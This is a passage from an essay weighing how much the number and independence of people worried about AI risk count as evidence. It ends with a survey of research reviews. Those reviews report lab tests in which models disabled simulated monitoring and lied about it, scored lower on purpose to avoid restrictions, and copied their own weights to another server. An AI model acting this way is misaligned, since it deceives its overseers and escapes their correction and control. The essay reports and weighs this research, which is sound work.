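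Treating the number of believers as evidence raises a second problem. Suppose one person's worry is 1.5 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. If 100 people reached the same view independently, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 400 quadrillion, and the outsider should be practically certain. Such certainty would be absurd if the 100 people read the same books and talk every day, since one mistake could have misled all of them.

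A formula from statistics corrects for this. If there are n people, and the correlation between any two people's judgements is ρ, the group is worth this many independent judgements:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the judgements are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The formula is based on how much a group's average estimate would vary by chance. If each person's estimate has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because shared errors don't cancel out. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable.

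For 100 people with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3. As a rough approximation, their combined likelihood ratio is then a little under 4, which would raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 29%. The table shows that enlarging the group adds little.

| Correlation | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
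| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ten people from a separate community, whose mistakes also had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, would count as 2.7 independent people. If their mistakes were unrelated to Berkeley's, those ten would add nearly as much evidence as the first hundred.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so it gives a fairly precise picture of what they think. But by the same formula, if their errors about AI are correlated at only 0.1, their answers provide about as much evidence as ten independent judgements on whether AI is dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI risk. Researchers could estimate it from forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known, by checking how often people from the same community were wrong in the same direction.

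### The same argument against calm

If a local cause makes a worried researcher's belief in AI risk unjustified, it also makes disbelief unjustified when that has a local cause. A software engineer in Tokyo who thinks AI extinction is science fiction might have considered it a real risk if she had studied at Berkeley. Living in Tokyo has no more bearing on whether AI is dangerous than living in Berkeley does, and she and her colleagues may also share newspapers, teachers and employers. A San Francisco investor whose friends all regard "doomers" as enemies of progress might likewise have reached a different view among different friends.

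Many people who are calm about AI risk have never made a judgement about it, so the two sides are not quite symmetrical. Someone who has never met the argument would be calm whether or not it was sound, so even millions of such people add almost nothing to the evidence that AI is safe. A researcher who studied the argument and rejected it does provide evidence, wherever they live. By the same reasoning, a recruit who skimmed the texts in a reading group and accepted the conclusion provides very little evidence of danger.

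A sceptic may answer that being unworried needs no special justification, since people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Believers reply that failed prophecies are the wrong comparison, because nobody has built machines more capable than people before. The two sides disagree about the starting odds, before considering anyone else's opinion. Tracing both views to local causes does not settle which odds are right, and someone who starts at one in a million will end up far from someone who starts at one in ten.

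### Whether location is irrelevant

Location may have some bearing on the truth of a belief if people near frontier companies see evidence that others don't. For example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic let it interview staff and see results from unreleased models, along with information about how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing AI.

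Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration in AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration became clear only with data from unreleased models. He argues that insiders had been alarmed for some time because of what they could see.

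However, he also reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Working in Berkeley among other safety groups had not given them the evidence that Anthropic's data later provided. Access to the companies seems to matter more than location. Early access also doesn't explain why the belief began where it did, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried long before there were any frontier systems to see. Faster progress gives people less time to solve the alignment problem, but it does not show that the resulting systems will be misaligned.

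Insiders can also be wrong about what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Employees may have reasons to exaggerate the danger, since a frightening model sounds powerful, and reasons to play it down, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. An employee's warning is therefore better evidence if it could lose them money than if it could make them richer. It is hard to tell which applies, because a warning may raise the share price in one month and lower it in another.

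### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known people who became concerned from outside the three centres. Both helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, Hinton in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, and both had dismissed Legg's early forecast before changing their minds in 2023. They did not need the movement's money or approval. If the danger were imaginary, they would be less likely to become worried than two new recruits in Berkeley, so their belief is stronger evidence that the danger is real.

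They are not completely independent witnesses, though. Hinton had worked for Google for a decade, so he was close to the industry even though he lived in Toronto. The two had also known each other for years and reacted to the same language models. By 2023 both had heard the argument that people in Berkeley and Oxford had spread, so they did not reach it on their own. If their judgements are correlated at 0.5, they carry as much evidence as about 1.3 independent judgements.

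Counting only the experts who changed their minds would also be misleading. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who saw the same progress and remained an optimist. Anyone who counts the two conversions as evidence of danger should also count LeCun's optimism as evidence against it. Together, the three provide some support for worry, but much less than Hinton and Bengio would alone. None of them lived in Berkeley, Oxford or London when they formed their views, so location is a poor explanation of why they disagree.

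### What anyone can now check

People who doubt all these witnesses can examine much of the evidence themselves. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes laboratory tests in which models switched off simulated monitoring after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about it. Models also scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one experiment, a model copied to a new server what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces).

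In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do so. When models showed such behaviour, they usually made basic mistakes or someone noticed. The report's advisers included people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including Japan and China, though they gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. Its contributors included people at Oxford and Berkeley, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. The report therefore depends less on a single community than most accounts of the risk do.

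A stricter review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of the authors rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and applied outside the laboratory. The review found loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study showed convincingly that a model had any of the eight properties, and none scored high on whether its results would apply in real use.

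The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. We might expect an employee there to find strong evidence of danger whether or not it existed, so this modest verdict is more informative than an alarming one would have been. The review also selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. On the other hand, it covered models only up to mid-2025.

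Two careful readings of public evidence can differ. Bengio and colleagues say that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and they count this as situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness as "weakly implausible", because the strongest study they reviewed found evidence against it. Two other studies found signs of it, but couldn't distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from facts it had memorised. The two reviews disagree because they looked at different models and studies and required different proof, not because of where the reviewers live.

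Some of these findings may already be out of date. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and judged that models could not yet work alone for long periods. Later in the year METR reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

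METR also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the incident happened at a real company, it partly weakens the complaint that worrying behaviour appears only in artificial settings, but a break-in alone doesn't show that a system is trying to take power from people.

People also disagree about what the measurements mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than forecasts based on METR's tests, and that the gap is growing. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but that a small rise in its score may represent a huge gain in ability or almost none. If so,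 even people who accept every score can disagree about how fast AI is improving.

The most important judgement is whether behaviour seen in today's models will become more dangerous as they grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues say there isn't enough evidence to tell. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because the test itself could cause the harm. A researcher in Osaka can rerun many of the published tests on models she pays to use, but not tests that are too dangerous for anyone to run.

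She also can't check the data that companies keep private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from its published report, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters again. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR shares a Berkeley building with other AI safety groups, relies mainly on philanthropy and gets free computing credits from the major AI companies. None of this shows that METR was wrong, but Anthropic could make the finding much more convincing by showing the same data to a second team with no ties to METR, such as one at a university in Tokyo or Seoul.
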